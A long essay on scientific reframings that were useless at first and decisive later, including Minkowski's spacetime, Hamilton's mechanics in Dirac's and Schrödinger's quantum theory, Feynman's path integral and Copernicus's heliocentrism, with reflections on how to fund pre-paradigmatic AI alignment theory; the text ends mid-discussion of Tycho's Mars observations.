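# Scientific reframings that had no use at first and proved decisive later

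## What it means for a scientific frame to enable nothing

Scientists sometimes redescribe a subject without finding out anything new about it. The new description fits the same observations and predicts the same results as the old one, and it may be harder to learn. Most such redescriptions probably come to nothing. A few turned out, years or even centuries later, to be what the next theory needed, and it is far from obvious that anyone could have identified them at the start. The question matters in practice wherever people must fund theory before it has a use, as they now do in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

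Special relativity is an example. In 1905 Albert Einstein worked out how to convert the times and distances measured by one observer into those measured by another moving past at a steady speed. He found that a clock carried round a closed loop at speed v for a time t comes back slow by about ½t(v/c)², where c is the speed of light. Einstein called this a "peculiar consequence" and, as the historian Scott Walter recounts in *Minkowski's Modern World* (2010), drew no further lesson from it about space and time.

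Three years later the mathematician Hermann Minkowski, one of Einstein's former teachers, described the same facts as geometry. Two observers in relative motion disagree about the distance and the time between two events, but they agree on the combination c²t² − x² − y² − z², where t is the separation in time and x, y and z are the separations in space. Similarly, turning the axes of a map changes the east-west and north-south distances between two towns but not the straight-line distance. Minkowski treated the combination as a kind of squared length in a four-dimensional spacetime. The time a clock shows is then the length of its path through spacetime, divided by c, and the travelling clock comes back slow because its spacetime path between the two meetings is shorter. A clock that moves at three-fifths of the speed of light for ten years shows eight. Einstein's formulas also give eight,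 so no experiment with clocks could favour one description over the other.

Minkowski's first full paper on the subject, in April 1908, was sixty pages of new notation with no figures. By July, Einstein and Laub (1908), in *On the Fundamental Electromagnetic Equations for Moving Bodies*, had derived its main equations again by ordinary methods, because the original made "rather great demands on the reader". They disputed one piece of Minkowski's physics, the expression for the force that fields exert on matter, but they simply did without his four-dimensional apparatus. In *Relativity*, a later book for general readers, Einstein still called Minkowski's contribution a "purely formal addition", yet he wrote in the same chapter that without Minkowski's idea the general theory of relativity might never have got out of its "long clothes", meaning a baby's gown. The general theory, which Einstein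 completed in 1915, explains gravity as the curvature of spacetime, and it made new predictions, such as how far the Sun bends starlight.

### Frames, affordances and latency

A frame is a way of describing a subject that fixes its basic quantities, its questions and what counts as an answer. Einstein in 1905 and Minkowski in 1908 used different frames for special relativity. Einstein's basic quantities were the readings of rods and clocks, and he asked how to convert one observer's readings into another's. Minkowski started from events and the intervals between them, and asked what stays the same for all observers. Replacing one frame with another for the same subject is a reframing, whether or not it brings new predictions.

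Philosophers usually require a little more than matching predictions before they call a reframing an equivalent reformulation of the old theory. Hunt (2020), in *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations*, gives two conditions: the formulations agree on every measurable consequence, and anything one expresses can be translated into the other without losing physically significant information.

An affordance is a prediction, calculation, measurement, intervention or device that a frame makes possible. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the word for the actions that surroundings allow, such as sitting on a chair. A frame's latency is the time between its statement and its first important affordance. A dead end is a frame that people pursued seriously and then dropped without gaining an important affordance in its own field.

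The last two definitions both leave room for judgement about what counts as "important". A frame still in its latency and one that will become a dead end can also look exactly alike to the people working on them. Any judgement that a frame is a dead end therefore always needs a date, because someone may later find a use for it.

### Predicting, calculating, building

A scientific frame can enable at least three kinds of things, so "it enabled nothing" is too coarse a description. A frame can let people predict observations that the older frame did not. It can let them calculate answers that the older frame implied but that people could get from it only with great labour, or not at all. It can also let them intervene in the world or build things, including new measuring instruments.

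*Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026) similarly distinguishes six functions of a single equation, including calculating, predicting and explaining. Calculating yields a definite value for some quantity, while predicting yields a consequence for the physical situation. Manipulating symbols without relating the result to any situation does not count as a function, and this test is useful for judging frames too. A change of notation that leaves everyone's abilities unchanged has enabled nothing in any sense.

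Joseph-Louis Lagrange's mechanics of the eighteenth century shows how a frame can bring calculation without prediction. Take a pendulum, a weight on a rigid rod of length l. In Newton's frame the physicist writes down gravity and the pull of the rod, splits both into components, and then eliminates the pull, which nobody wanted to know. In Lagrange's frame the physicist writes the energy of motion minus the energy of position as a function of one angle θ, and puts it through a standard equation. The rod's pull never appears. Both routes end at the same law, that the angle accelerates at −(g/l) sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With one pendulum the saving is slight. With a machine of many linked parts, and an unknown force at every joint, it is large. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) puts the gain cautiously: Lagrange's methods solve more problems than Newton's,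 or at least solve some of them more easily. *Between Laws and Models*, a philosophical study of Lagrangian mechanics, locates the value of such reformulations in a general scheme for solving problems. (William Rowan Hamilton's nineteenth-century version of mechanics began in much the same position and later proved its worth in quantum theory.)

A frame can also support accurate predictions without enabling intervention, and the reverse happens too. For two centuries after Newton, astronomers could predict eclipses and the return of comets with great accuracy, but they had no way to affect a planet's motion. In Victorian London, many reformers believed that foul air spread cholera. That frame was wrong and supported no precise predictions, but it gave them a reason to build sewers, which reduced cholera by carrying away the contaminated water that spread it.

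Minkowski's spacetime enabled no predictions in 1908, but it soon made calculation easier. The physicist Arnold Sommerfeld recommended it to colleagues as a technical simplification that made the "troublesome calculations" of Einstein and the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz irrelevant. In 1911, Max Laue put a streamlined version into the first German textbook on relativity and assured readers that they could use the method without believing in a four-dimensional world. According to Walter, separating the method from that belief cleared the way for physicists to accept spacetime. It therefore took about three years to become useful for calculation and about seven for prediction, if Minkowski gets a share of the credit for general relativity.

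The list of affordances doesn't include understanding, and philosophers disagree about whether that omits anything real. On one view, which Hunt attributes to Kareem Khalifa, understanding why something happens is just grasping a correct explanation of it, roughly as science does. Hunt's counterargument starts from equivalent formulations, which agree completely about how the world is. If explanations consist of facts about the world, equivalent formulations supply the same explanations. But a person can understand a spinning top through one formulation and not through the other. Hunt concludes that understanding involves more than having the explanation, and that it also depends on how a formulation organizes the information. A critic could accept every step of this argument and still call the difference a matter of convenience.

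In a passage quoted in *A Sharper Image* (2020), Richard Feynman grants that formulations with identical consequences are scientifically equivalent, but adds that they are "completely unequivalent when you are trying to guess new laws", because each suggests different guesses about what holds in a wider domain. Relativity fits this well, since it is hard even to state the idea that gravity might be curved spacetime until somebody has described spacetime as a geometry. *Between Laws and Models* mentions a case from quantum physics, where formulations on equal terms in the ordinary theory are no longer so in relativistic quantum field theory, and one of each pair "wins". Feynman's remark does not provide a way to tell beforehand which formulation will suggest the good guesses, and all of them can suggest bad ones.

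### Neglected results and idle tools

Long delays also have causes outside the frame. In 1866 Gregor Mendel published the results of crossing pea plants. When he crossed round-seeded and wrinkled-seeded lines, all the offspring had round seeds. The next generation had 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, so about one in four was wrinkled. Mendel explained the ratio by supposing that each plant carries two hereditary factors for a trait and passes on one. This also implied that only a third of the round seeds would breed true, and his plants confirmed it. Few people noticed until 1900, when Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak reported similar findings.

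Mendel's paper was neglected for thirty-four years but had almost no latency. A gardener with a plot of peas and a few free summers could have begun testing the ratios in 1867. Readers had some excuse, because Mendel's own later crosses of hawkweed failed to show the same pattern. Still, the affordance was there on the day of publication, and it only needed people to take it up. Better libraries or one well-placed enthusiast might have shortened the wait, but neither would have got a new prediction out of Minkowski's paper in 1908. Minkowski did not lack readers, since by Walter's count the number of papers on relativity rose from 32 in 1908 to 95 in 1910.

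The laser differs from these cases because the new ability existed and people knew about it, and only the demand was missing. When Theodore Maiman built the first one in 1960, it produced purer light than any earlier source, but people soon joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. Surgeons, surveyors and telephone companies later found uses for it.

A rough test for true latency is to ask whether a competent, attentive reader of the time, who needed whatever the work could offer, could have done something new with it straight away. If so, the delay came from neglect or lack of demand. If even that reader would have gained only a different way of seeing the subject, the frame itself had not yet enabled anything.

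### Paradigms, and fields without one

Much of the vocabulary for arguing about frames comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, is the set of concepts, methods and standards that a scientific community shares. It is more than a frame, which a single person can hold. Minkowski had a frame in 1908, and specialists in relativity had something closer to a paradigm after Laue's textbook.

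Kuhn described a cycle in which scientists use a paradigm to solve puzzles while results that don't fit it pile up. Eventually they lose confidence in the paradigm, reopen basic questions, and move to another one. In the pre-paradigmatic stage, before the first paradigm, researchers do not agree on problems, methods or standards of success. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* summarizes Kuhn as saying that research at this stage is little more than gathering facts at random.

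How well this picture fits history is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* reports controversy over whether any revolution in Kuhn's strict sense has ever happened. It also describes a disagreement that bears directly on young fields. Kuhn thought a field could normally sustain only one paradigm at a time, while Paul Feyerabend wanted scientists to develop many rival theories. Kuhn considered that impractical because a successful framework is so hard to develop.

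People who work on AI alignment often call their field pre-paradigmatic, especially agent foundations, the study of what agents are in general. Dovetail, a research group in that area, explains in a short wiki entry, *Pre-paradigmatic*, that researchers broadly agree on which phenomena and problems need a shared set of concepts, theories and methods, but don't yet have one. Much of the group's work is therefore looking for definitions.

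Whether a field counts as pre-paradigmatic depends on where one draws its boundaries. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey argues that the label doesn't fit mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how trained neural networks compute what they do, because the field took nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and earlier work on neural networks. Sharkey concedes that someone who sees the field as a branch of machine learning could quite reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic. Agent foundations has no parent field that is as easy to name.

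The alignment researcher Adam Shimi has argued that a field's lack of a paradigm doesn't mean it should get one soon. Shimi reduces the alignment problem to the phrase "make AIs well-behaved" and points out that both "AIs" and "well-behaved" are still vague. The field could get a single paradigm by fixing what both terms mean and having everyone work from those definitions. That would give it a well-defined problem, but possibly the wrong one, because the research that would show which meanings are right would stop. The field could also build the paradigm around a basic abstraction such as agency, in the hope that fully understanding it would make the solution plain. Shimi worries that this would take too long, since a field's first paradigm is usually ill-suited to the questions that later ones treat as fundamental, and the succession takes decades at best. Shimi would rather have several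 paradigms side by side, each open about its assumptions, which is closer to Feyerabend's position than to Kuhn's.

Some readers replied that they knew of nobody pushing for a single paradigm, and Shimi answered that the view had come up in conversation but almost never in print. The objection to a single paradigm is still useful as a warning. A frame determines what counts as an answer, so a community that adopts one early may spend years competently answering the wrong question. Minkowski's frame carried less of this risk because physicists could check it line by line against formulas they already had. Alignment has no established theory against which a new frame could be checked in this way.

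### Two ways to decide what to fund

A funder considering an unproven frame needs to judge its pursuit-worthiness, which means whether it deserves further work. A theory can deserve work before it deserves belief. Kuhn thought that scientists choose among frameworks by shared but imprecise values. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists these as accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is a frame's capacity to keep producing results beyond those it was built to give. For alignment, it adds the margin of safety under worst-case uncertainty, and it warns that high stakes can reward premature consensus. A new frame that does not yet enable anything has little accuracy to show, and nobody knows yet how fruitful it will be.

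Two competing criteria could fill that gap for alignment theory, the mathematical and conceptual work on how to make AI systems pursue intended goals. Under the affordance-first criterion, funders support theory in proportion to the uses that researchers have demonstrated or can name and test soon. Under the understanding-first criterion, they support it in proportion to how much it would explain, even if nobody can yet name a use.

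These two names are shorthand, and hardly anyone who holds either position uses them. The nearest term on the understanding-first side is "deconfusion", which comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that long specialized in alignment theory. According to *What just happened?*, a polemical history of alignment research, MIRI's Nate Soares described this work in 2015 as guided by the question of what would remain unsolvable even if the challenge were far simpler. The essay calls the other camp "pragmatic alignment", which is a looser match. The phrase covers a preference for empirical work with visible results, but the essay uses it to criticize people who accepted almost any argument that building more capable AI would help safety. Someone can reject such arguments entirely and still want theory to show a use before it is funded.

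## Hamilton's mechanics and its use in quantum theory

In 1834 William Rowan Hamilton, Ireland's Royal Astronomer, published a new method in mechanics. It gave the same motions as Newton's laws, and on easy problems it took longer. In 1925 and 1926 Paul Dirac and Erwin Schrödinger each used a different part of it to build quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms. This is one of the clearest known cases of an equivalent reformulation becoming indispensable, although it is an oversimplification to say that the method was useless for ninety years and then essential.

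### A falling stone, worked twice

Suppose somebody throws a one-kilogram stone straight down at 5 metres per second from a height of 30 metres. Take the acceleration due to gravity, g, as 10 metres per second squared and ignore air resistance. By Newton's law the stone gains 10 metres per second of speed every second. After t seconds its speed is 5 + 10t metres per second and it has fallen 5t + 5t² metres, so it lands after two seconds.

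Hamilton's route starts from energy. The stone's energy of motion is T = ½v², its energy of position at height y is gy, and their sum H stays constant during the fall. Here H is 12.5 + 300 = 312.5 joules. Hamilton then took a quantity that mathematicians already knew as the action, which adds up twice the energy of motion over the time the motion takes:

V = ∫ 2T dt

Hamilton's new idea was to treat V as a function of the motion's starting point, end point and energy, H. He called V the characteristic function because the whole motion can be worked out from its rates of change. Its rate of change with respect to the end point is the final momentum, with respect to the starting point it is the negative of the initial momentum, and with respect to H it is the time taken.

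Nakane and Fraser, in *The Early History of Hamilton-Jacobi Dynamics 1834-1837*, work out V for a falling body that starts at height b and reaches height y:

V = (1/3g) [ (2(H − gy))^(3/2) − (2(H − gb))^(3/2) ]

This looks worse than it is, since 2(H − gy) is just the square of the stone's speed at height y. Differentiating V with respect to H gives the time:

t = (1/g) [ √(2(H − gy)) − √(2(H − gb)) ]

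The first root is 25 at the ground and the second is 5 at the start, so t is (25 − 5)/10, or two seconds. To find the height at any other moment, one also differentiates V with respect to b, which shows that the second root is the initial downward speed u. Using this to eliminate H gives y = b − ut − ½gt², which is Newton's formula again.

The calculation also skips the hard part, finding V. Hamilton proved that V must satisfy a partial differential equation, an equation relating its rates of change in several variables. For the stone it is ½(∂V/∂y)² + gy = H, and a similar equation holds for the starting point. In principle one solves these equations and then derives the motion from V. But Nakane and Fraser found that Hamilton did not do this in any of the examples they examined. He solved the ordinary equations of motion first and computed V from the solution, so in practice one needed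 to know the motion before one could use the method. For two bodies attracting each other, his main illustration in 1834, he gave V without deriving it. Nakane and Fraser suspect he left the derivation out because it would have spoiled the demonstration.

### What Hamilton claimed

In the preface to *On a General Method in Dynamics*, Hamilton allowed that a critic might see no practical gain in his method, but he did not say that he agreed. The preface is nevertheless remembered as a confession that the method might be useless. The usual treatment of the sun and ten planets required thirty differential equations, which Hamilton replaced with the search for one function. He wrote that the difficulty was "at least transferred" from many equations of one kind to two of another, and that "even if it should be thought that no practical facility is gained", an "intellectual pleasure" might result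 from reducing the whole subject to a single relation. A few pages later he was much bolder, and wrote that the difficulty of mathematical dynamics "becomes henceforth reduced" to finding and using this function.

Hamilton also wrote that a full treatment might need "the labours of many years and many minds", and that mathematicians might eventually make a separate branch of analysis out of it.

The use he had in mind was astronomical. The planets pull on one another and slightly disturb each other's orbits, and he wanted a better way to calculate the disturbances. V was awkward for this because one had to eliminate H to bring in the time, as with the stone. In his *Second Essay on a General Method in Dynamics*, published in 1835, he therefore worked with a "principal function", S = V − tH, which depends on the time directly. There he also rewrote the equations of motion. Each coordinate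 q gets a partner, its momentum p, and one function H(q, p), the total energy, fixes how both change:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For a stone of mass m, H is p²/2m + mgq. The first equation then gives the velocity as p/m, and the second gives the force as −mg. Physicists now call H the Hamiltonian. Hamilton seems to have valued this formulation chiefly for his method of successive approximation, which starts from an undisturbed orbit and corrects it repeatedly.

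### What people got from it before 1925

The mathematician Carl Jacobi probably read Hamilton's essays in the summer of 1836. He admired the central theorem but complained that Hamilton had drawn "no essential uses" from it. Nakane and Fraser think this was unfair to Hamilton's work on disturbed orbits, which Jacobi seems hardly to have read. Still, Jacobi made the method much more usable. He dropped the second differential equation and showed that any solution of the first works if it contains enough adjustable constants. Hamilton had assumed that these constants were the starting positions, but Jacobi showed that they need not be.

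For a planet circling the sun, Jacobi switched to polar coordinates (a distance and two angles), which split the equation into parts with one variable each that he could integrate separately. With a cleverer choice of coordinates, he did the same for a particle attracted by two fixed centres, a problem Leonhard Euler had already solved by other means, and for the shortest paths on the surface of an ellipsoid, which Jacobi had been the first to find. He admitted that there was no rule for choosing the coordinates, and advised finding a good substitution first and then looking for problems that it solves.

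Jacobi's famous conserved quantity for a comet moving under the pull of the sun and one planet does not belong on this list. He announced it in July 1836, and astronomers used it for the rest of the century, but Nakane and Fraser say he had not yet read Hamilton when he announced it.

Astronomers took up the method gradually. Arthur Cayley (1858), in *On Sir W. R. Hamilton's Method*, noted that it described the relative motion of three or more bodies with a single "disturbing function", though with a defect that Hamilton himself had noticed. Charles Delaunay then used paired coordinates and momenta in a theory of the Moon's motion that filled two volumes, published in 1860 and 1867. In 1916 Paul Epstein and Karl Schwarzschild used Jacobi's separation of variables and Niels Bohr's rules for the atom to calculate how an electric field splits the spectral lines of hydrogen.

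Hamilton's mechanics made new calculations possible within about five years, and atomic physicists were using it nine years before Dirac did. Until the twentieth century, it produced no predictions that Newton's laws did not already imply. The delay before it became useful could be five years or ninety, depending on which of these uses one counts as important.

Unlike Hamilton's, Lagrange's mechanics of 1788 was useful as soon as it appeared, because it let people analyse linked mechanisms without finding the unknown forces at the joints. Hamilton called it "a kind of scientific poem", but he thought physics was moving away from rods and hinges and would eventually deal only with points that attract and repel each other. He was therefore aiming at problems without joints, where Lagrange's main advantage doesn't apply.

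### Dirac and the Poisson bracket, 1925

By 1925 physicists knew that each frequency of light from an atom belongs to a jump between two of its states. That June Werner Heisenberg proposed to replace the position of an electron, x, with a table of numbers x(n, m), one for each pair of states n and m. To multiply two such tables one adds up products over all intermediate states k:

xy(n, m) = Σ x(n, k) y(k, m)

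Under this rule, xy and yx usually differ. According to Gottfried's *P.A.M. Dirac and the Discovery of Quantum Mechanics* (2003), Heisenberg was sure he had done something important but thought the difference was a flaw that somebody would have to fix.

Dirac was a 23-year-old research student at Cambridge when his supervisor passed him the proofs of Heisenberg's paper. He came to think that the difference xy − yx was the heart of the matter. In a recollection that *Dirac and relativistic quantum mechanics* reprints, he described a Sunday walk in October on which he was meant to be resting. The difference reminded him of something he had once read about in advanced books on dynamics, the Poisson bracket. For two quantities x and y that depend on a coordinate q and its momentum p, the bracket is

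[x, y] = (∂x/∂q)(∂y/∂p) − (∂x/∂p)(∂y/∂q)

Siméon Poisson had introduced such brackets in 1809, before Hamilton, to study planetary orbits. In Hamilton's variables they take this short form. Swapping x and y reverses the bracket's sign, as it does for xy − yx. Dirac wasn't sure he remembered the definition correctly, and he spent a restless night waiting for the library to open.

The argument in Dirac (1925), in *The Fundamental Equations of Quantum Mechanics*, runs as follows:

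1. Atoms in very high states behave almost classically. Dirac took n and m large and close together, and found that xy − yx turns into ih/2π times the Poisson bracket, where h is Planck's constant and i is the square root of −1.
2. He then assumed that xy − yx = (ih/2π)[x, y] holds exactly, for low states as well as high ones. He made no attempt to derive this from the classical theory.
3. The bracket of a coordinate with its own momentum is 1, so qp − pq = ih/2π. This replaced the special rules that physicists had used to pick out the allowed states, and Heisenberg's own condition follows from it.
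4. In Hamilton's mechanics any quantity x changes at the rate [x, H]. With step 2, this becomes a law of motion for quantum theory.

For the stone, the equations of motion stay the same in quantum theory, but the symbols in them multiply differently. The classical brackets are [q, H] = p/m and [p, H] = −mg, which are Hamilton's two equations. Working out qH − Hq with the rule in step 3 gives (ih/2π)(p/m), so the velocity is again p/m. Dirac held that the equations of classical mechanics were not at fault and only the operations performed on them needed changing, so physicists could carry over everything they knew from the classical theory.

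The bracket made explicit how the new theory passed over into the classical one. Heisenberg had complained to Wolfgang Pauli on 23 October that he could not clarify this transition, according to a letter quoted in *Quantum Mechanical Commutator*.

Max Born and Pascual Jordan submitted a paper with the same main results less than two weeks before Dirac, without using the Poisson bracket, so quantum mechanics may not have depended on Dirac's memory of a textbook. But they too worked with Hamilton's coordinates and momenta, whereas Heisenberg had started from an equation of motion in Newton's form. Gottfried credits Dirac, and Born and Jordan, with turning Heisenberg's "rather fragmentary scheme" into a consistent theory closely related to Hamilton's mechanics. The evidence that Hamilton's reframing was decisive is therefore quite good, and stronger than the evidence that the bracket was.

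### Schrödinger and the analogy with light, 1926

Hamilton had come to mechanics from optics, and he told readers of his 1834 essay that its principle was only another form of an idea he had already applied to light. For rays spreading from a lamp through empty space, V is the distance travelled, √(x² + y²) in a plane, and it satisfies

(∂V/∂x)² + (∂V/∂y)² = 1

In glass or any other medium, the square of the refractive index replaces the 1, and for a particle, the square of its momentum replaces it. A particle moving through a field of force therefore follows the same path as a light ray in a medium whose refractive index is proportional to the particle's momentum.

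Rays only approximate the behaviour of light, which is a wave, and they do so well only when its wavelength is tiny compared with the slits and lenses in its way. Schrödinger asked whether mechanics, which had the mathematics of rays, might also approximate a wave theory. Louis de Broglie had suggested in 1924 that a particle of momentum p has a wavelength h/p. For the stone as it lands, the wavelength is about 3 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, far too short to matter. For the electron in a hydrogen atom, it is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the length of the orbit in Bohr's model. Mechanics should therefore fail inside atoms for the same reason that ray optics fails at a very narrow slit.

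It remained to write down the waves. The standard equation for a steady wave ψ of wavelength λ is ∇²ψ + (2π/λ)²ψ = 0, where ∇² measures how sharply the wave curves in space. Put h/p for λ, and use the fact that p² is 2m(E − U), where E is the total energy and U the energy of position. The result is Schrödinger's equation for a steady state:

∇²ψ + (8π²m/h²)(E − U)ψ = 0

For an electron bound to a hydrogen nucleus, this equation has solutions that stay finite and approach zero far from the nucleus only for certain values of E. Those values match the energies that physicists had inferred from hydrogen's spectrum. Bohr had needed a special rule to derive them.

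Schrödinger published the optical reasoning only in his second paper. His first, in January 1926, took Hamilton's partial differential equation in the form Jacobi had given it, changed the unknown function by a substitution he hardly explained, and went on to hydrogen. Hamilton could not have taken the same step in 1834, though people sometimes suggest he could, because his equation contains no wavelength and nobody at the time had evidence for h or any reason to think that matter has waves. Schrödinger learned from the analogy with optics what kind of equation to look for, but the value of h came from experiments on radiation and atoms.

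Heisenberg and Dirac at first disliked Schrödinger's waves, which they thought made atoms look misleadingly easy to picture. Within months they found the waves indispensable, and by the summer of 1926, as Gottfried recounts, both were using them for systems of several particles.

### Minkowski's spacetime again

Hermann Minkowski's four-dimensional version of special relativity also seemed useless at first, but it proved important much sooner than Hamilton's mechanics did. Einstein reportedly dismissed it at first as superfluous learnedness. Early in 1912 he was trying to describe gravity with a single varying quantity, the speed of light. Later that year, in Zurich, he began working with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann and built on Minkowski's interval instead. In the interval, the squares of the time and the three distances have the same coefficients everywhere (c², −1, −1 and −1). Einstein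 let them vary from place to place, added mixed terms such as a time multiplied by a distance, and used the ten resulting coefficients to describe gravity. That October he told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that he had gained great respect for mathematics, whose subtler parts he had naively regarded as a luxury. Einstein's later praise for Minkowski, a former teacher who died in January 1909, might be generosity, but the equations that Einstein and Grossmann published in 1913 contain the generalized interval, which is separate evidence that he relied on Minkowski's work.

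The falling stone connects the two cases. In general relativity, a clock at height y runs faster than one on the ground by the fraction gy/c², and a clock moving at speed v runs slower by v²/2c². Over the whole fall, a clock on the stone gains −S/mc² on a clock on the ground, where S is Hamilton's principal function. For the stone thrown from 30 metres, S is about −108, so its clock gains roughly 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. A freely falling body takes the path on which its clock gains the most, at least over short distances.

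Einstein had two advantages over anyone who read Hamilton's essays in 1835. He was already stuck on a definite problem, gravity, and Bernhard Riemann and others had already worked out the mathematics of curved spaces. These advantages probably explain much of why the reframing took seven years to prove useful in Einstein's case and ninety in Hamilton's.

### Why equivalent frames differ in use

According to Adam Shimi, one theory can be more useful than another with all the same consequences because people don't see everything that follows from what they know. A perfect reasoner would gain nothing from a reframing, but everyone else has worked out only a small part of the consequences, and a new frame makes different ones easier to find. For example, anyone who understands Roman numerals has, in principle, all the information needed to multiply XLVII by XIX, but few people would want to do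 so without changing the notation.

Dirac's case fits Shimi's explanation well. Newton's laws already implied every fact about the Poisson brackets of a planet or a stone. But Dirac had to recognize a pattern, and he could only do that because the bracket had a name, a formula and a place in the textbooks. Joshua Hunt similarly holds that understanding depends partly on how a formulation organizes information. Shimi's explanation shows why a reframing can help, but it is too broad to be a guide, because it applies just as well to all the rewritings that never helped anybody.

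In his 1965 Nobel lecture, Richard Feynman described how, as a student, he wanted a quantum version of an unusual theory of electricity in which charges act directly on each other after a delay. The action in that theory involved positions at two different times. It had no momentum variable and hence no Hamiltonian, which the textbook method of constructing a quantum theory required. At a beer party in a Princeton tavern, he asked a visiting physicist, Herbert Jehle, whether anyone had started from the action instead. Jehle knew of a paper in which Dirac had said that the quantity that carries a quantum wave from one instant to the next is "analogous" to exp(iLε/ħ), where ε is the short time between the instants, ħ is h/2π, and L is the Lagrangian, the kinetic energy minus the potential energy.

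Feynman asked what use that was, and Jehle teased him that Americans always want to find a use for everything. Feynman then tried setting the two equal, found that they were proportional instead, and got Schrödinger's equation once he put in a constant. By combining many short steps, he then got a third form of quantum mechanics. In it, one adds up a term exp(iS/ħ) for every path a particle could take from one point to another, where S is the sum of L over time along that path. The terms from neighbouring paths mostly cancel, except near the path on which small changes hardly affect S. For large objects, that is the path Newton's laws give.

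Hamilton had known in 1835 that S is stationary in this sense along the true path. Nakane and Fraser report that he treated this as a by-product of his theory, and that Jacobi later called it merely a "symbolic equation", presumably because the quantity inside the integral had no clear physical meaning. Neither of them could easily have foreseen that this part of the theory would be important.

The new form was equivalent to the others and much quicker for some purposes. The physicist Slotnick had spent six months calculating how an electron scatters off a neutron in one special case. Feynman solved the general case in an evening, using methods that had grown out of his work on the reformulation. The theory he had originally wanted, which came from the same point of view, failed because its quantum version gave complex energies and the probabilities of all outcomes did not add up to one.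 He conceded that his path method was "not absolutely necessary" to the final theory.

Feynman called equivalent theories "not psychologically identical" for someone trying to guess new laws, and he wanted physics students as a group to know many formulations in case the truth lay in an unfashionable direction. But he also said that a person who takes up a peculiar viewpoint will most likely get nothing from it except special clarity on some problems that existing theory can already handle.

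### Whether the formulations are really equivalent

Some philosophers deny that Hamilton's mechanics and Lagrange's are the same theory. If they are right, Hamilton's may not be an equivalent reformulation of Lagrange's, and its later success may have come from content that was new in 1834.

Erik Curiel and Thomas Barrett have compared the mathematical structures of Lagrange's and Hamilton's mechanics. In Lagrange's mechanics, the state of a system consists of positions and velocities, and velocity is by definition the rate of change of position. In Hamilton's, it consists of positions and momenta, and the theory allows transformations that mix the two so thoroughly that the geometry does not show which variables were the positions. Curiel argues that the two structures differ and that ordinary classical systems have the structure of Lagrange's theory. Barrett finds that the theories are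 equivalent for well-behaved systems under one way of making them precise, but not under another.

Hamilton's method of 1834 also differs in scope, since it does not cover a stone that loses energy to friction as it falls through air. Hamilton knew that his method required conservation of energy, but this did not worry him because he thought apparent exceptions came from an incomplete view of how bodies act on each other. Jacobi soon extended the method to forces that vary with time. Feynman's delayed forces are a different kind of exception because they have an action but no Hamiltonian.

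None of this gave anyone in 1834 a new prediction. For the particles and forces that Hamilton considered, every solution can be translated into Newton's terms and back, and no observation could tell the theories apart. The objection therefore doesn't affect the question of latency, but it matters more for explaining the later success. Dirac kept the freedom to mix positions and momenta, which Curiel regards as foreign to classical systems. His 1925 paper carries the classical test for a legitimate new set of coordinates and momenta directly into quantum theory. The structural difference could have been studied from the start, but before 1925 there was little reason to think that Hamilton's structure described nature better.

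## Copernicus and the atom: frames that waited for data and instruments

Hamilton and Minkowski redescribed theories that physicists already accepted, so no observation could favour their versions over the old ones. Nicolaus Copernicus and the first people to explain gases by moving particles took a greater risk by making claims about the world that their rivals denied. Yet for decades, and in the case of gases for more than a century, people could do little or nothing with those claims because the data, instruments and mathematics they needed did not exist yet.

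### What Copernicus had in 1543

Ptolemy's astronomy, from the second century, put the Earth at rest near the centre of the universe. Each planet moved on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travelled along a larger circle around the Earth. Observations of Mars showed that its epicycle was about two-thirds the size of its larger circle, but not how big either circle was. An astronomer could double both circles and still predict the same directions in the sky. Each planet's circles could be rescaled separately in this way, so the observations left the planets' relative distances unknown.

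Copernicus put the Sun in the middle, with the Earth and the other planets circling it. Mars's epicycle is then an effect of watching Mars from a moving Earth. The ratio of 2 to 3 between the epicycle and Mars's main circle means that the Earth's orbit is two-thirds the size of Mars's, so Mars is about 1.5 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. The epicycles of Jupiter and Saturn reflect the same orbit of the Earth, which gives all the distances a common unit. Venus never appears more than about 46° from the Sun, so its distance from the Sun is sin 46°, or 0.72 of the Earth's. Copernicus complained that earlier astronomers had never found this "fixed symmetry of its parts", and Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, calls it a profound simplification.

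The new frame also explained retrograde motion. The planets mostly drift eastward against the stars, but now and then each one stops and moves backwards for some weeks before going on. In Copernicus's theory, Mars seems to move backwards when the faster Earth overtakes it, much as a slow car seems to slide backwards when seen from a faster one. This must happen when Mars is opposite the Sun in the sky, which matches what observers see. Ptolemy's theory put the backward motion in the same place, but only because he had tied the timing of each outer planet's epicycle to the Sun, and his only reason for doing so was that it worked.

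Copernicus's mechanism was no simpler than Ptolemy's. He still insisted on circular motion and needed small extra circles to match the observations. By Gingerich's count, he used 18 circles for the longitudes of the Sun, Moon and planets, where Ptolemy had used 15. He also had no physics to explain how the Earth could move without anybody feeling it.

### Five degrees on Mars

Astronomers looked up the planets in printed tables. The Alfonsine Tables of the thirteenth century came from Ptolemy's theory, and in 1551 Erasmus Reinhold published the Prutenic Tables, which he had computed from Copernicus's. Johannes Kepler's Rudolphine Tables followed in 1627. Mars was the hardest test. (A degree has 60 minutes of arc, written 60′, and the full Moon is about 30′ wide.)

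| Tables | Arrangement | Largest errors for Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Alfonsine, thirteenth century | Earth at the centre, circles | about 5° |
| Prutenic, 1551 | Sun at the centre, circles | about 5° |
| Rudolphine, 1627 | Sun at the centre, ellipses | about 2′ |

In August 1593, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe observed the worst errors in the tables' predictions for Mars. *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it* (Gingerich, 2011) reproduces the entry from his log book. Tycho found Mars at a longitude of 346° 7½′, while the Copernican tables put it more than 4° behind that and the Alfonsine tables more than 5° ahead.

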